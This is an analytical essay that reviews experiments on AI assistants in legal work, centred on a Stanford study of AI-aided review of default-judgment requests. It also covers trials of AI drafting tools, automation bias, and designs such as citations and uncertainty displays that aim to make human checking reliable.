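If a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment, which lets it collect the money, for example by taking part of the person's wages. Before granting one, court staff must check that the company's papers meet the legal requirements, with no opposing lawyer to point out faults. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends as many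 as 30,000 such requests a year for manual review, and that its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. In 4 percent, a major defect should have prevented judgment. In 10 percent, the court should have awarded less, and in 32 percent, the company should have had to correct its papers first.

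The researchers, most of them at Stanford, built an assistant that checks seven requirements. Software converts the case file (about 55 pages) to text and retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant to each question. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then picks out the quotations and tables it needs. A program searches the original file for each one and discards any it can't find. The model uses the rest to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and briefly explains why, with links to the highlighted passages. This check prevents the assistant from citing invented quotations, but the assistant can still miss a decisive page that the software didn't retrieve.

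To test it, the team recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes in a course designed with one of the court's own research attorneys. The students were then randomly split between two rooms, and only those in one room saw the assistant's recommendations. Everyone reviewed the same number of cases, 12, using the same checklist, and had ten minutes for each. When time ran out, the website marked every unfinished item as satisfied. Other law students had created the answer key, spending about 14 minutes on each case. Three of them coded every case independently, and the majority answer counted as correct.

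The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9 percent less time, which is a saving of about a minute and a half per case. Those figures come from the version of July 2026, which analyses 204 reviews per group. An earlier version by the same team, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, had 217 reviews per group and reported a gain of 4.9 points with the same saving in time. The later version leaves out 12 of the original 200 cases, mostly because fewer than three people had coded them. (Sixty-six students with 12 cases each should have produced almost 800 reviews. The description of the method doesn't explain why the analysis uses only about half that number.)

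### Fewer false alarms, but few extra defects found

The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many wrong decisions lie behind them. Each group made 204 decisions on each requirement.

| Requirement | Actual defects | Errors, students alone | Errors, assistant alone | Errors, students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and lawsuit in time | 32 | 45 | 27 | 24 |
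| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 29 | 12 | 11 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 31 | 23 | 16 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 25 | 17 | 14 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 20 | 14 | 19 |
| Total | 89 | 167 | 106 | 91 |

The assistant cut the students' errors from 167 to 91. But as in the opioid study, accuracy alone is a poor measure, because someone who marked every requirement as satisfied without opening a file would have made only 89.

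The precision and recall figures show that students working without help missed 22 of the 89 defects and raised 145 false alarms. With the assistant, they missed 14 and raised 77. Almost nine tenths of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. A false alarm can hold up a valid claim, but a missed defect can cost someone wages that the company had no right to take.

Six of the eight extra defects that the assisted students found concerned a single requirement, that the company must not ask for more than it claimed in its complaint. Assisted students found 17 of those 18 defects, and students working alone found 11. On the other requirements combined, assisted students found 58 of 71 defects and students working alone found 56, though assisted students found one fewer on the debtor's address. In the earlier version, recall fell with the assistant from 0.75 to 0.67 on the address and from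 0.82 to 0.76 on the written-off balance. These falls amount to one or two cases each, so they are weak evidence that the assistant made anyone overlook defects, and the small rises on other requirements are equally weak evidence that it helped.

The rule for unfinished items makes the figures harder to interpret. About 94 percent of the requirements were satisfied, so a student who ran out of time usually got credit for a correct answer. When an unfinished item had a defect, it counted as a miss. Students without the assistant were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which means some of the defects they "missed" may be ones they never reached.

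The students rejected too much, while the court's staff rejected almost nothing. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the team audited, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Court staff therefore have few false alarms to eliminate and many missed defects to find. The assistant might help them more than it helped the students, particularly since they have less than half as much time per case. But they might also accept its "satisfied" recommendations as readily as they now accept the companies' papers. In the earlier version, the team mentions plans for a year-long study at the court before any permanent use.

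### Did the students improve on the assistant?

Complementarity also requires the assisted students to do better than the assistant. They made 91 errors to the assistant's 106, and did better on six of the seven requirements and worse on one. In the earlier version, they did better on four, tied on two and did worse on one. Leaving out a dozen cases in the later version turned both ties into wins, which is unsurprising because the margins in that version are between one and seven decisions out of 204.

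Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the advantage over the assistant to be statistically significant. The error counts show why it is hard to establish. Suppose the students corrected c of the assistant's mistakes and wrongly overturned w of its correct recommendations. Then

106 − c + w = 91

and c must be 15 more than w. The researchers report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, which means at least 54 of the 106. They must then have overturned at least 39 correct recommendations as well. If they had caught all 106 mistakes, they would have overturned 91 correct ones. In either case, they were right in only 54 to 58 percent of the decisions in which they overruled the assistant. A lead of 15 would arise by chance between 12 and 29 percent of the time, and more often than that if some students were consistently better than others.

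The study is therefore good evidence that the assistant makes novices faster and reduces their errors, but weak evidence that novices improve on the assistant. The first finding may be enough for a court that won't let software decide cases. But the students' overrides are less reassuring if the court hopes a person will catch the tool's mistakes. On the requirement that the amounts match, the students made five more errors than they would have made by accepting every recommendation.

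Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreements with the answer key. On the date of last payment, the assisted students matched the key 88 percent of the time, which is also how often the people who made the key agreed with one another. Taking the majority of three answers makes the key more reliable than any one person's coding, but it can't settle a question on which careful readers differ.

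This arrangement seems to suit work that requires searching many pages for a particular fact. Students saved the most time, 30 to 34 percent, on four requirements of that kind. Checking a highlighted date takes much less time than finding it. Tracing who has owned a debt requires more reasoning after the documents are found, and the saving on that task was 18 percent, which could have been due to chance.

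### Trials of AI-assisted drafting

In other experiments, law students used an AI tool for writing and analysis, and researchers graded the finished work. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster at realistic legal tasks but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of two newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview works through a problem before answering, while Vincent AI, a legal research product, bases its answers on retrieved legal sources. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. The tasks were typical of a new lawyer's work. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists them as an email to a client,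 a memo for a partner, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate cases, a persuasive letter and the analysis of a complaint. The graders did not know who had used which tool. Two law firms helped pay for the study, and the tools' makers provided free access but no money.

Both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved quality on four of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports gains of about 10 to 28 percent for o1-preview and 8 to 15 percent for Vincent AI. It also reports that students finished five of the tasks in 12 to 37 percent less time. Neither tool improved the nondisclosure agreement.

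However, most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence that the tools made the work more accurate was mixed, except for o1-preview on the complaint, where everything the student needed was in one document. Poor writing sometimes warns a supervising lawyer that the author has not understood the law, and these tools may remove that warning without correcting the misunderstanding.

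The students' finished assignments contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent AI. With up to 254 assignments per tool, that is about one hallucination per 23 assignments for o1-preview and one per 85 for Vincent AI. If each hallucination arose independently, a split this uneven would occur by chance about six times in 100. Schwarcz and colleagues report that students also produced hallucinations without AI, and that Vincent AI did not increase the number.

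These 14 hallucinations are the ones students left in their work. Like the filings in Charlotin's database, they don't give a catch rate, because the published results don't include how many hallucinations the tools produced.

The form of the assistance matters too. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students answered questions about three legal complaints with a one-sentence AI summary, shading on the words that had most influenced the summary, both, or neither. Shading alone made students about 30 percent faster with no measured loss of quality. The summary alone made no difference, and the two together saved less time than shading alone. In a parallel study, students divided their time between the parts of a complaint in the same way with and without shading, which suggests that shading did not make them skip the unshaded text.

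This experiment could not test whether students notice bad AI output, because Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints for which two lawyers had judged the model's summary ready to publish. Of 100 complaints, 58 met that standard, and the other 42 would have been more interesting for a study of checking.

In an earlier study that Nielsen and colleagues describe, two legally trained employees whose job was to check such summaries took 83 seconds per summary with the same kind of shading and 148 seconds without it. They also reported trusting the summaries more with the shading. The researchers could not measure whether the employees missed more mistakes, because both had to hand in work of acceptable quality. The shading may have helped them verify the summaries, or it may only have reassured them.

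### When the AI revises a person's draft

In a trial published in April 2026, four University of Minnesota law professors gave about 100 students a problem in an unfamiliar area of property law. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a memo on the law from five sources, and the other wrote it without AI. Both groups then took a short test without notes or AI and wrote a second memo applying the law to a client's case, again without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini, reversing the usual order in which AI drafts and a person revises. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant whom the professors thank for comments on a draft, describes the design.

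Students who used AI for the first memo did 50 to 70 percent better on it and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better when they later applied the law without AI, although the professors had expected AI use to weaken their understanding. Part of that advantage may have come from better notes, since the students had their first memos in front of them. The test without notes, a cleaner measure of understanding, showed no loss.

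The results were less encouraging at the revision stage, where weak drafts often improved but strong ones sometimes got worse. The professors interpret this as AI replacing careful thought, and advise lawyers against using it when tired or short of time. Their explanation is plausible, since a good writer with 20 minutes left may accept a fluent change that removes a necessary qualification. But the results would look somewhat similar even if the AI had done nothing. Some drafts score highly partly because the grader was generous or the student was lucky, and those scores tend to fall at the next grading, while unluckily low ones tend to rise. The professors could have measured how much of the change was due to this by having some students revise without Gemini, but every student used it.

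### Nobody has counted the planted errors that lawyers catch

No published experiment appears to have measured how many planted errors lawyers find in AI-drafted legal work, broken down by type of error and the lawyers' experience. In the Stanford study, which comes closest, students caught more than half of the assistant's real mistakes. But each recommendation answered a yes-or-no question and came with the relevant passage, which made it far easier to check than a long memo.

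There is even less evidence on how a reviewer's experience affects the errors they catch. All the trials described above that measured quality used law students. Worledge and colleagues mention one experiment with practising lawyers, in which four specialists in software licences saved considerable time with an AI tool, but the experiment did not measure how their accuracy changed. No one has tested whether a senior lawyer would catch more errors than a student because she knows the law better, or fewer because she reads faster and has seen the tool be right many times.

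In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted citation errors into a set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five AI models to find them. GPT-5, working in several steps with search tools, found 84.4 percent. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was only 55 percent. That implies a precision of about 41 percent, meaning that roughly three of every five citations it flagged were correct. Williams notes that the models reliably found invented cases and mismatched names but were unreliable on wrong page references and misdescribed content.

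Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported a similar difference. They considered misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors. In one defender's example, someone asks an AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool describes a split among the state's courts and cites a real case, but the case doesn't support the answer, which the user would discover only by reading it. The defenders could describe only the errors they noticed, so the interviews don't measure how many they missed.

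The best test for errors of omission comes from psychology. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten published papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. The combined total counts an error as found if any system objected to it. Litvak did not count false objections, so a person using the combined list might have had to read a great many. The test had no human reviewers, but it suggests that adding more machines helps least with omissions, which lawyers already find hardest to see.

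### The average result in other fields

Because there are so few legal experiments, evidence from other fields matters more. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. This second gap averaged about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest, and results varied widely between experiments.

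Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. This is presumably because people who are less accurate than a tool also tend to be poor judges of when it is wrong. Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating content than at making decisions, although relatively few of the experiments involved creating content.

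The Stanford experiment had both unfavourable conditions. It was a decision task, and the assistant was more accurate than the unassisted students on every requirement. Based on the meta-analysis, students using the assistant would be expected to do worse than the assistant alone, but they did slightly better. The links to the evidence may have helped them, or the small lead may be luck. According to Campagner and colleagues, people using a more accurate AI do worse than the AI alone when they overrule it wrongly more often than rightly. The students were close to that point, since their overrides were right only slightly more than half the time.

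The drafting trials had no group in which the AI worked alone, so they can't show whether students improved the AI's answers or made them worse. Students with o1-preview wrote better memos than students without AI, but the researchers didn't grade o1-preview's unedited answers for comparison. The meta-analysis gives some reason to expect better results in drafting than in document review. But it covered experiments published before mid-2023, few of which involved tools that could draft a legal memo, so it is a weak guide to the systems of 2026.

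### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is easy to understand from the reviewer's point of view. The Stanford assistant was wrong in 106 of 1,428 recommendations, so a student had to check about 13 to find one mistake. If a tool is wrong once in 100 times, a reviewer has to check about 100 answers to find one mistake, and may reasonably start to skim. A more accurate tool can then fail to improve the final result. For example, if a tool makes ten mistakes and an alert reviewer catches seven, three remain. If an improved version makes only four mistakes but the reviewer has relaxed and catches one, three still remain.

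People may accept a tool's answer because it is right or well argued, so acceptance alone doesn't show bias. To detect bias, researchers need to know what similar people would have decided without the advice. The Stanford team made this comparison and found that, on most requirements, assisted students accepted a wrong recommendation in a few cases where students working alone got the answer right. Correct advice prevented a mistake in more cases than that. Redgrave's opioid study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much bias contributed to its expert's changed decisions.

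Legal professionals can also make the opposite mistake and give a machine's advice too little weight. In their review of earlier research, Nielsen and colleagues describe how Virginia gave judges a risk score in 2002, hoping to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges often departed from the score, showing more leniency to young defendants and less to Black defendants, and the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall. Other studies of such scores found little effect on decisions. These judges had long experience and their own view of the case, unlike students on their first day with an unfamiliar task. A firm that introduces an AI reviewer may therefore find that its junior lawyers trust it too much while its partners ignore it.

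### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the tool's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others, in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. The 199 participants worked on a nutrition task with a simulated AI. They followed wrong advice less often under these designs than when the AI simply showed its answer with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so lawyers at a firm that adopted them might well click through the first step without thinking.

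The remedy would also eliminate the time the assistant saves. In the Stanford study, a student working alone needed about 49 seconds per requirement, and the assistant reduced this to about 37. A student who first decided alone and then compared that decision with the assistant's would need more than 49 seconds. A court could reserve the procedure for the requirements that matter most, such as whether the company sued in time.

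Reaching a conclusion before seeing the AI's suggestions does not fully protect people either. The Minnesota students wrote their second memos without AI, so they had reached their own conclusions before Gemini suggested changes, yet some of the stronger memos still got worse. Letting the AI comment on a finished draft but not rewrite it might help, because the author would have to make each change by hand, but the trial did not test this.

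### Citations in place of explanations

Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which a tool's explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Evidence that the reader can check seems to work better. In one of the experiments they cite, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues showed 308 people answers from a language model with and without explanations and sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones.

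The Stanford team designed its assistant with this research in mind, but its experiment can't confirm that the citations helped, because one group saw recommendations, explanations and citations together and the other saw none of them. A third group with recommendations but no citations would have separated the effects.

Citations also do little to help the student catch omissions. The assistant may cite the complaint for the date of the last payment when a bank statement elsewhere in the file shows an earlier date that would make the lawsuit too late. The student would have to search beyond the cited pages to find that statement, which would use up the time the citations saved.

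### Showing uncertainty

A tool could also flag uncertain answers so that the reader checks them more carefully. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, although they still accepted some wrong answers.

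This works only if the tool reports lower confidence when it is wrong, and legal tools may not do so. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three general AI systems on Indian contract law and measured how often each gave a wrong answer with high confidence. The rate was 6.7 percent for ChatGPT, 15 percent for Perplexity and 31.7 percent for Meta AI. Meta AI often applied rules that a later amendment had changed, while rating its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. A lawyer who used those ratings to decide what to check would skip many of the answers that most needed checking. A model trained on the old rule has no basis for lowering its confidence unless the prompt or search results show the change.

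The same researchers surveyed 380 Indian law students. Students who had encountered several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. The researchers suggest that people learn to check after the tool has misled them, and they recommend teaching students with adversarial exercises. The results are equally consistent with the reverse explanation, that students who check more citations discover more invented ones. The survey also relied on students' reports of their own checking and did not test how many errors they caught.
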